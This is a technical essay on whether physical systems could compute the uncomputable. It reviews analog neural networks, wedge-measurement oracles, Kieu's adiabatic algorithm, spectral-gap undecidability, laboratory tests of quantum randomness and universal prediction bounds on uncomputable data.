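Such a height is uncomputable only to a limited degree. A slope is the limit of ratios that a program can calculate, so it is limit computable, and a program with a halting oracle could compute it. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) classifies such derivatives in a hierarchy of real numbers that resembles the arithmetical hierarchy, and applies the classification to wave equations and electrical circuits.

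Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, replied that the result depends on how the initial wave is described. In their approach, a computation receives ever better approximations of its input and returns ever better approximations of its output. A program can calculate the later wave if the input describes the initial wave's slopes as well as its heights, but not if it describes only the heights. A program can also do so in Sobolev spaces, where two waves count as close only if both their heights and their slopes are close on average. This condition is natural for physics because a wave's energy depends on its slopes.

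Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, considers three ways an experimenter could try to use the wave as a computer. The first is to prepare the exact initial wave, which would take infinitely many exact settings. The second is to prepare a series of initial waves whose heights come closer and closer to the right ones. Their slopes may still be far off, so the resulting waves need not converge on anything. The third is to control the slopes as well. The resulting waves would then converge on the uncomputable one, but no program can list the slopes to set, so the experimenter would already have to know the answers that the wave was supposed to provide.

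Weihrauch adds that Zhong proved a similar result for the Schrödinger equation of a single quantum particle, so the particle's future states also seem to be computable.

### Neural networks with real-valued weights

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied finite networks of simple units that update in step. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed *weights*, adds the results, and applies the function σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. These networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute if their weights are rational. If the weights can be any real numbers, a network can contain an uncomputable number explicitly as a weight, and such networks can decide any question about whole numbers.

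The extra power comes from using a weight as an infinite lookup table. Let b<sub>k</sub> be 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't, and store all these answers in one number:

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{2b_k + 1}{4^k}$$

In base 4, every digit of w is a 1 or a 3. If the first digit is 1, then w lies below 1/2, and if it is 3, then w is at least 3/4. The gap matters because σ is continuous and could not separate two cases that lie arbitrarily close together. The network reads the first answer and then shifts the remaining digits forward:

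$$b_1 = \sigma(4w - 2), \qquad w' = \sigma(4w - 2b_1 - 1)$$

It repeats this k times to find out whether program k halts.

This is slow relative to the length of the question, because there are about 2ⁿ programs of n bits. In a number of steps polynomial in n, the network can read only polynomially many digits. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with this time limit can decide exactly the problems in the class P/poly, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time when given a polynomially long "advice" string that depends only on the input's length. The class contains some uncomputable problems because the advice need not be computable.

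Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that such a network produces uncomputable output only because someone has put uncomputable weights into it. The rational case supports him, since the same network with rational weights computes only what a Turing machine can. To build the halting network, an engineer would have to set w to the right value, which would require already having the answers to the halting problem.

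Siegelmann responds that nature may contain uncomputable constants that affect a system whether or not anyone can measure them, so a network might have such a weight without an engineer choosing it. But like the mineral rod that Ord imagined, the weight would be useful only if someone knew what it encoded. A random weight would almost certainly not help, because Gerald Sacks proved in the 1960s that, with probability one, a random infinite sequence does not enable a Turing machine to solve the halting problem.

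Noise would be a problem even if someone supplied the right weight. Each shift multiplies both w and any error in it by 4. An error that starts at one part in a trillion is as large as the number itself after about 20 shifts, when the network has read about 20 answers. A trillion times more precision would yield only about 20 more. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that if noise affects every step, then under mild assumptions about the noise, such a network can recognize no more than a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Such a machine can do much less than a Turing machine, so the network loses much of its ordinary computing power as well as hypercomputation.

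### Measurements as oracles

Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker put the uncomputable quantity in an experiment, which an ordinary Turing machine controls and uses as an oracle. Their standard example is a cannon that fires particles at a wedge whose tip is at an unknown height y between 0 and 1. Particles that arrive above the tip bounce up into one detector, and those that arrive below it bounce down into another. The computer first fires from a height of 1/2, then from 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and so on, learning one more binary digit of y with each shot.

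With a perfectly sharp tip, every shot takes the same time, and the machine can decide everything in P/poly in polynomial time, just as the network can. In *The Impact of Models of a Physical Oracle on Computational Power* (2012), Beggs, Costa and Tucker replaced the sharp tip with a smooth curve. A particle that hits a smooth wedge close to its tip bounces almost straight back and drifts only slowly towards a detector. To find the kth digit, the cannon must fire from within about 2^(−k) of the tip, and the time this shot takes grows at least as fast as 2^k. In n² steps, for example, the computer can obtain only about 2 log₂ n digits.

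The advice therefore shrinks from polynomial to logarithmic length, and the class shrinks from P/poly to P/log*. The star means that each advice string must also work for all shorter inputs, which is natural when the advice consists of the first digits of a single number. Beggs and colleagues argue that many other measurements also take exponential time.

P/log* still contains uncomputable problems. Suppose the kth digit of y encodes whether program k halts, and the computer must decide this when given a string of 2^k ones. It needs only that digit, and the input is long enough to allow the exponential time the measurement takes. The oracle is very slow, but the computer can still use it to solve problems that no Turing machine can.

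The scheme can still work if the cannon is never quite on target, provided its error has a fixed and known distribution. The computer can then estimate y from the fraction of particles that go up. Each further digit takes about four times as many shots. At a million shots per second, 20 digits take about two weeks and 40 digits take about 38 billion years. The resulting class, BPP//log*, is the counterpart of P/log* for machines that use randomness and may make rare errors. Noise does more damage to the network because it corrupts the stored number as the network moves it around. The wedge stays in place, so the computer can measure it repeatedly and average out the errors.

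The scheme fails because it assumes that y has infinitely many digits. Newtonian physics lets a wedge have an exact position, but a real wedge is made of moving atoms. If it is a metre high, an atom's width already limits its position to about 33 binary digits. Davis's objection applies here too, because someone has to place the wedge.

### Measurable numbers

In their 1986 essay *Computability and Physical Theories*, Robert Geroch and James Hartle (2018) call a number w *measurable* if finite instructions let a technician determine it to within any given error ε. The technician has plenty of raw materials, but they must be "unprepared", just as a computer's memory must be blank at the start. This condition is a general way to exclude answers that someone has supplied in advance.

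A number is measurable in a physical theory only if a technician could measure it by following finite instructions, starting from raw materials. In a theory of ideal solids, π is measurable because the technician can turn a disk on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter. The ratio of the lengths of two rods that someone has already prepared is not measurable, because allowing prepared objects would make every number measurable. For the same reason, the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's is not measurable, but the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is. The halting network and the wedge fail this test because nobody could write finite instructions for making them.

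Every computable number is measurable, because the instructions can direct the technician to build a computer and run a program. Geroch and Hartle ask whether every measurable number is also computable. The question is meaningful only for numbers whose value the theory specifies. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, leaves the strength of the electric force to experiment, so it does not define that number in a way that would let one examine its computability. For the numbers that familiar theories specify, Geroch and Hartle argue that the answer is yes, because one can solve the equations numerically. A counterexample would have to be a device that anyone can build from a finite description and that produces an uncomputable number.

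### Kieu's quantum algorithm

In 2001, Tien Kieu proposed a device for solving Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. A device that solved this for all equations would also solve the halting problem. Kieu's device needs no uncomputable input, because the equation contains all the information it requires.

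A *Hamiltonian* is the mathematical object that gives the possible energies of a quantum system and governs how it changes. Kieu assigns one quantum oscillator to each unknown. An oscillator holds a whole number of energy quanta, and the operator N<sub>i</sub> counts the quanta in oscillator i. For an equation D(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>) = 0, the Hamiltonian is

$$H_D = D(N_1, \ldots, N_k)^2$$

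In a simple example from *Effectively calculable quantum mechanics* (Bolotin 2018), the equation x₃ = x₁ + x₂ becomes the energy (N₃ − N₂ − N₁)², which is zero exactly when the counts N₁, N₂ and N₃ solve the equation. In general, the lowest possible energy is zero if an equation has a solution and at least 1 if it doesn't. In a sense, the oscillators can test all of the infinitely many combinations of counts at once.

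The remaining task is to bring the system into its state of lowest energy, its *ground state*. Kieu starts with a Hamiltonian H<sub>I</sub> whose ground state is easy to prepare and changes it slowly into H<sub>D</sub> over a total time T:

$$H(t) = \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big) H_I + \frac{t}{T}\, H_D$$

According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system stays close to its ground state if the change is slow enough. At the end, one counts the quanta and puts the numbers into the equation. The answer is yes if they solve it, and no if they don't and the system was in its ground state.

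A "no" is therefore reliable only if the run time T was long enough, and the time needed depends on how close the second-lowest energy comes to the lowest during the run. To test whether T was long enough, Kieu proposed repeating the run many times and taking any result that appears with probability above one half as the ground state. If there is no such result, one increases T and tries again.

Boris Tsirelson argued in 2001 that the algorithm does not work. In a 2006 paper, Warren Smith refuted the test with three counterexamples, small matrices for which a state other than the ground state ends up with a probability above one half. The test must also fail for some equations because an ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities of the results for any given T to any desired precision. If the test were always right, the computer could try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on until a result passed,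 and so solve Hilbert's tenth problem without any quantum apparatus. Amit Hagar and Alexandre Korolev (2007) also concluded that the experimenter cannot tell when to stop.

Andrew Hodges (2005) raised the separate problem of precision. The smallest solution of x² = 991y² + 1 in positive whole numbers has an x with 30 digits and a y with 29. The apparatus would recognize this solution only if the coefficient 991 were accurate to about 56 decimal places. No program can calculate from an arbitrary equation how large its smallest solution might be, so no program can calculate the required precision either. The method therefore needs unlimited accuracy in the Hamiltonian, just as the network needed a weight with infinitely many digits.

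Superposition alone does not solve the halting problem either. Svozil considers a quantum computer that outputs its answer to whether a program halts as a quantum bit. Turing's contradiction no longer arises, because an equal superposition of "halts" and "runs forever" stays the same when the two are swapped. But measuring the bit gives each answer with probability one half, so it does not reveal whether the program halts.

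### Undecidable properties of infinite systems

Some quantum systems have properties that encode the halting problem. The best known is the *spectral gap*, the difference between a material's lowest and second-lowest energies, which determines much of its behaviour at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can determine whether a material has a gap from a description of the forces between neighbouring particles.

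"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf) considers particles on an L × L square grid, with the same forces everywhere, and lets L grow without limit. The system is *gapped* if it has a unique ground state and the gap between its two lowest energies stays above some fixed positive value for all large L. It is *gapless* if the possible energies above the lowest one form a continuous range in the limit. For every whole number n, the paper constructs forces that make the system gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if it doesn't.

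One of the numbers that describe the forces contains the binary digits of n. The ground state contains the history of a quantum computation that reads these digits and then runs the Turing machine on them. An extra term in the forces raises the energy if the machine halts. On its own, this effect would disappear as the system grows. Cubitt and colleagues therefore arrange the particles in a pattern that never repeats as a whole but contains many squares of each size 4, 16, 64 and so on. A separate copy of the computation runs along an edge of every square. If the machine halts, every square large enough for the machine to finish adds a little energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total energy grows without limit, and a simple state with a gap of at least 1 is left as the ground state.

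A physicist could not solve the halting problem by making the material for a given n and measuring its gap. Every real sample is finite, and its energies can be computed from a finite matrix. A sample also shows the effect of halting only if it contains squares large enough for the machine to halt in. If the machine needs a trillion steps to halt, a small sample looks the same as one for a machine that runs forever. The physicist would learn no more from testing ever larger samples than from running the program and waiting.

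*Computability in Quantum Mechanics* draws the same distinction for any system in which one can build a Turing machine, for example out of colliding billiard balls. Some questions about the long-run behaviour of the balls are undecidable, but a program can still calculate where they will be at any given time.

The encoding can also be very fragile. A later construction extended the undecidability to one-dimensional chains of particles. Markers divide the chain into segments, and each segment lowers the energy slightly. For a segment of ten sites, the reduction is at most 2^(−1024), or about 10^(−308) in the model's units. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) add an arbitrarily small energy penalty ε for each marker. The penalty exceeds the reduction from any long segment, so repeated copies of a long computation no longer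 lower the chain's energy. They prove that, for every ε above zero, the energies of chains up to a critical length, the same for every input, determine whether the system has a gap. A finite calculation can therefore decide the question. The proof covers only this chain and this kind of disturbance, and whether the two-dimensional system is equally fragile remains open.

### Quantum gravity and "non-algorithmic" truths

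A fundamental theory might specify a measurable number that no program can compute. Geroch and Hartle saw a possible case in quantum gravity, where one approach calculates the average value of a quantity by summing over all possible four-dimensional spacetimes, of every topology. In practice, one builds the spacetimes from n points joined into simple blocks, calculates the average for that n, and then increases n. The calculation must count each topology only once, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of such four-dimensional shapes whether they have the same topology.

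Geroch and Hartle give several reasons why the worry might be unfounded. A number can be computable even if one method of calculating it fails. Their example is the sum of 3^(−n)/L(n), where L(n) is the number of steps that the nth program takes to halt, with a term of zero if it never does. This sum is computable, even though the formula seems to require a solution to the halting problem, because a program that has already run for a very long time adds almost nothing to the sum, whether or not it later halts. Physicists might also decide to leave the duplicates in, or the final theory might not involve such a sum.

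Geroch and Hartle think that if the worry proved justified, the theory would still make definite predictions, but physicists might need a new idea to calculate each further decimal place. They call this an inconvenience rather than a disaster. It would be more serious for a universal predictor, because a laboratory that measured the predicted number to ever more digits would produce a sequence that no program generates.

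Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the much stronger claim that the universe cannot be a simulation. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms from which everything else is calculated. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that such a system, if it is consistent and can express arithmetic, cannot prove some true statements. They argue that some of these statements are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, and they cite the spectral gap as evidence that undecidable facts occur in physics. To cover these facts, they add a "truth predicate" that no algorithm can reproduce and hold that it exists in nature just as the geometry of general relativity does. They conclude that no simulation could reproduce the universe, since any simulation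 is an algorithm.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it ever settles down, yet any computer can run the game. Commenters in the online discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* made the same objection. If a pattern never settles down, a simulation of it won't either, and the computer doesn't need a proof of this to calculate the next step. To show that no algorithm could run the universe, one would need a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

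The objection succeeds, because Faizal and colleagues do not identify such a process. They assert without derivation that unprovable statements correspond to black hole states, and the undecidability of the spectral gap arises only in infinite systems. They also misstate a theorem by Chaitin, claiming that a formal system cannot decide any sentence above a certain complexity. The theorem limits proofs that a particular string is complex. For example, a sentence stating that a long random number equals itself is as complex as the number but trivial to prove. Their best candidate is the collapse of quantum states through gravity, which Roger Penrose has long suspected is uncomputable, but they give no experimentally testable law for it.

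Redden's argument is weak where he cites the Church-Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be realizable. Only the physical version of the thesis would rule one out, and that version is what is in dispute. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) describes a framework by David Wolpert that has the same limit. Wolpert proves that if some universe can simulate ours accurately, nothing prevents ours from simulating that one. But he assumes the physical Church-Turing thesis, so his theorem is not evidence about whether nature contains anything uncomputable.

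## Laboratory tests of uncomputable randomness

The neural network and the wedge could compute more than a Turing machine can only if someone first supplied an uncomputable number. Quantum measurement may produce uncomputable output without being given such a number. When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, quantum theory assigns a probability of one half to each of its two possible paths, and on the standard interpretation nothing determines which one it takes. A device that records 0 for one path and 1 for the other is a quantum random number generator. Software generators expand a short seed by a fixed algorithm, so their output, called pseudo-random, is computable. Since 2010 several groups have compared the two kinds of output to look for differences caused by uncomputability.

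### The argument from value indefiniteness

If quantum results behave like tosses of a fair coin, an infinite sequence of them is uncomputable with probability one, but not with certainty, because a fair coin could in principle land heads forever. *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2012) argues for the stronger claim that the sequence is certain to be uncomputable.

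The tests start from a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967. Take a quantum system with three distinguishable states, such as a particle of spin 1. A full measurement settles three yes-no questions at once, and exactly one answer is yes. Each question belongs to many such triples. Kochen and Specker showed that nobody can assign answers to all the questions in advance so that every triple contains exactly one yes and each question keeps its answer in every triple. Their theorem does not identify which questions lack a predetermined answer, so the questions that experimenters ask might all have one.

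Abbott and colleagues closed this gap. Suppose the system is in state ψ, so that the answer to "is it in ψ?" is yes, and let φ be another state with

$$\sqrt{5/14} \;\le\; |\langle\psi|\phi\rangle| \;\le\; 3/\sqrt{14}$$

This overlap, between about 0.60 and 0.80, measures how similar the two states are. If the answer to "is it in φ?" were already yes, the rule of one yes per triple would force further answers through a network of linked triples, until one triple contained three noes. If the answer were no, the answer for a third state would have to be yes, which leads to the same contradiction. The question therefore has no answer before the measurement, and the quantity is *value indefinite*.

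Their proposed generator prepares a particle with spin 0 along one axis and measures its spin along a perpendicular axis. The result is never 0, and +1 and −1 each have probability one half. Both outcomes have an overlap of 1/√2 (about 0.71) with the prepared state, so both are value indefinite. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues, 2023) uses a later version of the theorem that covers every overlap strictly between 0 and 1, so a slight misalignment of the apparatus does not matter.

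The last step adapts a principle from Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. If a program gives every result correctly, each result corresponds to a definite value that existed before the measurement. Value-indefinite quantities have no such values, so no program can print the sequence. By the same reasoning, no program can correctly give even an infinite selection of its bits, a property called *bi-immunity*.

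Quantum theory gives an endless run of zeros probability 0 but does not rule it out. This principle does rule it out, because it treats any computable sequence as a sign that the results were fixed beforehand. Without the principle, the argument supports only the weaker claim that the sequence is uncomputable with probability one. Two other assumptions are open to dispute. One is that each measurement has a single result, which the many-worlds interpretation denies. The other is that a predetermined result does not depend on which other measurements are made with it, which Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, denies.

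### Deterministic models of Bell correlations

*Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) reaches a related conclusion without assuming quantum theory. In a Bell test, two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each choose one of two settings in every round and get one of two results. The results are too strongly correlated for any model in which each result depends only on the local setting and information shared in advance. A deterministic model can reproduce these correlations only if at least one result, say Bob's, depends on the other experimenter's setting. This influence may stay hidden inside the model, so that Alice cannot use it to send messages.

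Bendersky and colleagues prove that it cannot stay hidden if the model is computable. Let B(x, y, n) be Bob's result in round n when Alice's setting is x and his own is y. Bob does not know the function B, but he and Alice know an upper limit on how long a program needs to compute it. They alternate between two kinds of rounds:

- In a learning round, both use settings that they agreed on in advance. Bob goes through a list of all programs that respect the time limit and adopts the first one that fits his results so far.
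- In a signalling round, Alice uses a bit of her message as her setting. Bob uses his current program to choose, where possible, a setting for which his result would reveal hers.

Bob eventually discards every wrong program that comes before a right one, so from some round on he reads the message correctly, although he can't tell when he has reached that round. The schedule of rounds must be unpredictable to every program that runs within the time limit. Otherwise Bob might settle on a program that fits the learning rounds but is wrong in the signalling rounds. A slower program can generate such a schedule, so Alice and Bob don't need true randomness.

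If they are far enough apart, the message arrives before light could. Anyone who rejects faster-than-light messages must therefore reject computable deterministic models of these correlations. Requiring a known time limit is a modest restriction, since physics appears to limit how many operations per second a system of a given mass can perform.

But the theorem does not show that nature hypercomputes. Standard quantum theory avoids that conclusion by leaving the results to chance, and Bohmian mechanics avoids it because its initial conditions are random and nobody can know them. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves a related result. If the setting sequences are incompressible and signalling is impossible, the results of certain Bell experiments are uncomputable even for a machine given the settings. This result is also conditional, because the experimenters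 must already have a source of uncomputable settings.

### What a finite sample can show

These arguments concern infinite sequences, and a laboratory produces only finite ones. Every finite string is computable, because a program can contain a copy of it and print it. An uncomputable sequence could also start with a billion zeros. Adding or removing finitely many bits never changes whether a sequence is computable, so no finite sample can establish whether the sequence it came from is computable.

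Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, give the example of a box that prints the binary digits of π from the ten-billionth onward. Its output would pass the standard statistical tests, even though a short program can generate every digit.

Experimenters have therefore looked for indirect signs. The most ambitious tests use random bits to check whether a number is prime. The Solovay-Strassen method picks a number i between 1 and n − 1 and does a quick calculation with i and n. If n is prime, every i passes. If n is composite, at least half of the possible i's fail, but the chosen one may still pass. In 1978 Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that a composite number never passes all the checks supplied by a sufficiently long string that no much shorter program can print. An ideal coin very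 probably produces such strings, but a pseudo-random generator does not, so the quantum bits might be better at exposing composite numbers.

### The experiments

*Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) compared five sources, using ten strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) from each. Two were quantum devices that send photons at a beam splitter, the commercial Quantis and a generator in Vienna. The other three were the software packages Mathematica and Maple, and the digits of π. The primality test and an entropy test found no differences. A compression-based test separated Quantis from some of the other sources. The clearest differences appeared in a test of *Borel normality*, which checks whether all short blocks of bits are equally common, and in a random walk that steps up for each 1 and down for each 0.

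These differences point to imperfect hardware, although Calude and colleagues took them as evidence of uncomputability. In the normality test, the blocks were several times more uneven in the quantum strings than in the software's. In the random walk, Quantis covered an average range of about 211,000 steps and Vienna 153,000, compared with 82,000 to 125,000 for the computable sources. A fair coin would average about 105,000. Both quantum devices were further from an ideal coin than any of the computable sources, as one would expect if their bits were slightly biased or correlated.

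Abbott and colleagues designed four primality tests and applied them to a superconducting circuit that implements the three-state generator described above. They compared 80 strings from the circuit, each 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits long, with 80 from π and 80 from each of four software generators. The first three tests used *Carmichael numbers*, which are composite numbers that are unusually hard to tell from primes.

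The first and third tests found no significant differences. The second, which counts the bits needed to show that all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits are composite, found one. When Abbott and colleagues swapped all the 0s and 1s, which cannot affect computability, the difference reversed direction, so it probably came from bias. The fourth test counts *violations*, cases in which a small composite number passes every check. It distinguished the quantum strings from those of three of the software generators, but only before the swap, and Abbott and colleagues considered the result ambiguous.

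Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the four tests on four software generators and two quantum ones, using 100 strings of about 1.7 billion bits from each and all 8,220,777 Carmichael numbers up to 10²⁰. They found no difference that pointed to uncomputability.

Their second quantum source also served as a check on the tests. It was so slow that they had only 64,000 original bits for each string, which they repeated more than 26,000 times to reach the full length. The resulting strings are extremely compressible, yet the first and third tests did not distinguish them from the others. In the fourth test, the unswapped strings produced no violations at all, the score the Chaitin-Schwartz theorem predicts for a perfectly random string. These strings scored so well only because they contained few different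 blocks to try, so the number of violations is a poor measure of randomness at these lengths.

Agüero Trejo and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2023 that they had shown uncomputability experimentally for the first time. They ran the fourth test on ten strings of 2³² bits from each of three sources: an improved three-state quantum generator and two software generators. For the number 9, the quantum strings averaged 536 violations and the software strings 266 and 260. For 15, the averages were 132, 60 and 58. The difference was significant (p = 0.0047).

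But it goes in the wrong direction, since random strings should produce no violations. Agüero Trejo and colleagues suggest that better randomness produces more distinct blocks and so more chances of a violation. However, the rates that Kavulich and colleagues measured, including those for a quantum source with very little bias, imply about 258 violations for 9 in a string of this length. The software generators match that figure, but the new quantum generator does not.

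A bias toward zeros could explain this. The number 9 passes the check only if i is 1 or 8, which correspond to the bit triples 000 and 111, so a surplus of zeros produces more violations. If about 56% of the bits were zeros, the number of violations would roughly double. Such an imbalance is plausible because the apparatus identified its three states correctly only 95%, 88% and 78% of the time. Agüero Trejo and colleagues report no test with the 0s and 1s swapped.

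Cryptography also gives a general reason to doubt that better tests would help. Cryptographers assume that for some software generators, no efficient algorithm can tell the output from true coin tosses, except with negligible probability. In *Indistinguishability between quantum randomness and pseudo-randomness under efficiently calculable randomness measures* (2023), Tsurumaru, Ichikawa and colleagues point out that an ideal quantum generator is a source of true coin tosses. If the assumption holds, no practical test can distinguish an ideal quantum generator from every software generator. The assumption is unproved, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

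Tsurumaru and colleagues also examined 100 strings of 20,000 bits from an IBM quantum computer, in which 48.5% of the bits were ones. Software-generated strings with a similar imbalance scored about the same on compressibility and normality. The lack of a reliable difference in these experiments is not evidence against uncomputability, because a perfect fair coin would have given the same result.

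### Uncomputable sequences and computable laws

Even if quantum results are uncomputable, their probabilities can be computable, as they are for a fair coin. Quantum theory gives the results of the quantum generators simple probabilities, such as 1/2 and 1/4, which a universal predictor can learn.

The law that gives probability 1 to the digits of Omega is uncomputable, because anyone who could calculate its probabilities could determine the digits. A coin also has an uncomputable law if its chance of landing heads is an uncomputable number.

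The difference matters for computation as well as prediction. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a machine with a fair coin computes a particular function with positive probability, an ordinary Turing machine can compute it too.

To see why, suppose that such a machine exists. Then, after some finite series of opening tosses, it computes f with probability above one half. An ordinary program can contain that series. To find f(n), the program simulates the machine on all possible further tosses in parallel and waits until continuations with a total probability above one half have given the same value. That value must be f(n), because wrong values have a total probability below one half.

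A machine with a coin can print an uncomputable sequence by copying its tosses. But it prints a different sequence on each run, and nobody can choose which. However it is programmed, the probability that it prints the answers to the halting problem, for example, is zero.

The theorem also holds for a biased coin if the bias is a computable number. It fails if the bias is uncomputable, because a machine can estimate the bias from the frequency of heads. Suppose the probability of heads were the number w that stores the halting answers in the neural network. The coin would then be a very slow halting oracle. A machine could read the first ten answers with high confidence after about ten trillion tosses, and it could read any finite number of answers with more tosses.

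## Theorems on universal prediction when the data source is uncomputable

Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers every sequence whose probabilities a program can calculate. Weaker guarantees remain when no program can calculate them. One applies to uncomputable laws that stay close to a computable law. Another limits how much more the predictor can lose in total than a rival predictor on any sequence of bits, including the digits of Omega.

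### Computable laws

A universal predictor can handle an uncomputable sequence, such as the results of tossing a fair coin, if the probability distribution that generates it is computable. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) describes a sequence that alternates successive digits of π with random digits. The probability that the predictor assigns approaches 1 for each correct digit of π and 1/10 for each possible value of a random digit.

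This convergence has probability one, so it may fail on particular sequences as long as those sequences together have probability zero. For some universal priors, it fails on the digits of Omega.

### Uncomputable laws close to a computable one

The convergence proof uses the computability of the law only in its last step. For any true law μ, computable or not, the first n bits x<sub>1:n</sub> satisfy

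$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\right]$$

If μ belongs to the mixture, dominance caps the logarithm. If it doesn't, a nearby law that does belong can stand in for it. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, inserts such a law, μ̂, and splits the logarithm in two:

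$$\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu}{M}\right] = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\hat\mu}{M}\right] + \mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\right] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_{\hat\mu}} + D_n(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$$

The last term, the expected logarithm of μ/μ̂, is the *divergence* of the computable law from the true one. If it stays below some constant for all n, the total squared error is finite and the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

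For example, let the kth toss of a coin land heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(4k) if program k halts, and 1/2 if it doesn't. No program can calculate these probabilities for every k, because doing so would solve the halting problem. But the coin approaches a fair one so quickly that its total divergence from a fair coin is at most about 0.21. This adds about 0.1 to the bound on the predictor's squared error for a fair coin. The predictor gets the probabilities right in the long run without information about which programs halt.

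A law can also be uncomputable because it mixes computable laws in uncomputable proportions. Suppose the data follow one of two computable laws, chosen at the start with probabilities that no program can calculate. M still dominates the combined law, with a constant at least as large as the smaller of the two laws' weights in M.

If a coin has a fixed but uncomputable bias, the divergence of a predictor that assumes a slightly different, computable bias grows by the same amount with every toss. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) therefore uses computable predictors that estimate the bias as they go. The simplest is Laplace's rule, which gives heads the probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses. If the true bias is near one half, the rule's divergence is about 6.2 after a million tosses and 13.1 after a trillion. M's bound exceeds this divergence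 only by a constant, so M's average squared error per toss goes to zero, even if the bias encodes the answers to the halting problem. More generally, Hutter notes that M predicts well if some computable predictor has a divergence that grows more slowly than the number of observations.

### The regret bound

The remaining guarantee needs no law at all. It uses *log loss*, which is −log₂ p if the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came next. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add up, and M's total loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x). The *regret* of M relative to a rival ν is the difference between their totals, and dominance limits it immediately:

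$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} \;=\; \log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

The bound holds for every string x and every rival hypothesis in the mixture, which includes all computable predictors. The derivation does not depend on where x came from, so the bound also holds for data from a halting oracle or from an opponent who chooses each bit to make the mixture predict badly.

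If the rival ν has a weight of 2^(−20), M never falls more than 20 bits behind it, however many bits they predict. Suppose two gamblers start with the same sum and bet at even odds, one dividing her stakes according to M and the other according to ν. The gambler who follows M always has at least about a millionth of the other's wealth. This guarantees little after ten bets, but a great deal if the other gambler doubles her money a thousand times.

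The bound limits total loss, not the error of any single prediction. If the rival's total loss is finite, so is M's, and M's probabilities for the correct bits must approach 1. But suppose the rival gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − 1/t at each step t from the second onward. Its predictions approach certainty, yet its total loss after n steps is log₂ n, which grows without limit. Each time n grows a thousandfold, the bound allows M to give one more correct bit a probability of only one in a thousand. Sterkenburg points out that the bound cannot in general be strengthened to rule this out. A mixture need not converge to the correct bits on every sequence where one of its members does.

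### A table of halting answers

An uncomputable sequence can be very easy to predict. Suppose a device reports, in order of length, whether each program of up to L bits halts. There are 2^(L+1) − 1 such programs, including the empty one. Knowing the number h that halt is enough to recover all the answers, as in Ord's example of a thousand programs. For each L and h, the mixture therefore contains a hypothesis that runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have halted, then prints a 1 for each program that halted and a 0 for each of the others.

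With the correct h, this hypothesis predicts every answer. Its description needs L + 1 bits for h, about 2 log₂ L bits for L in a code that marks its own end, and a fixed number c of bits for the instructions. The regret bound then gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(\text{table})} \;\le\; L + 1 + 2\log_2 L + c$$

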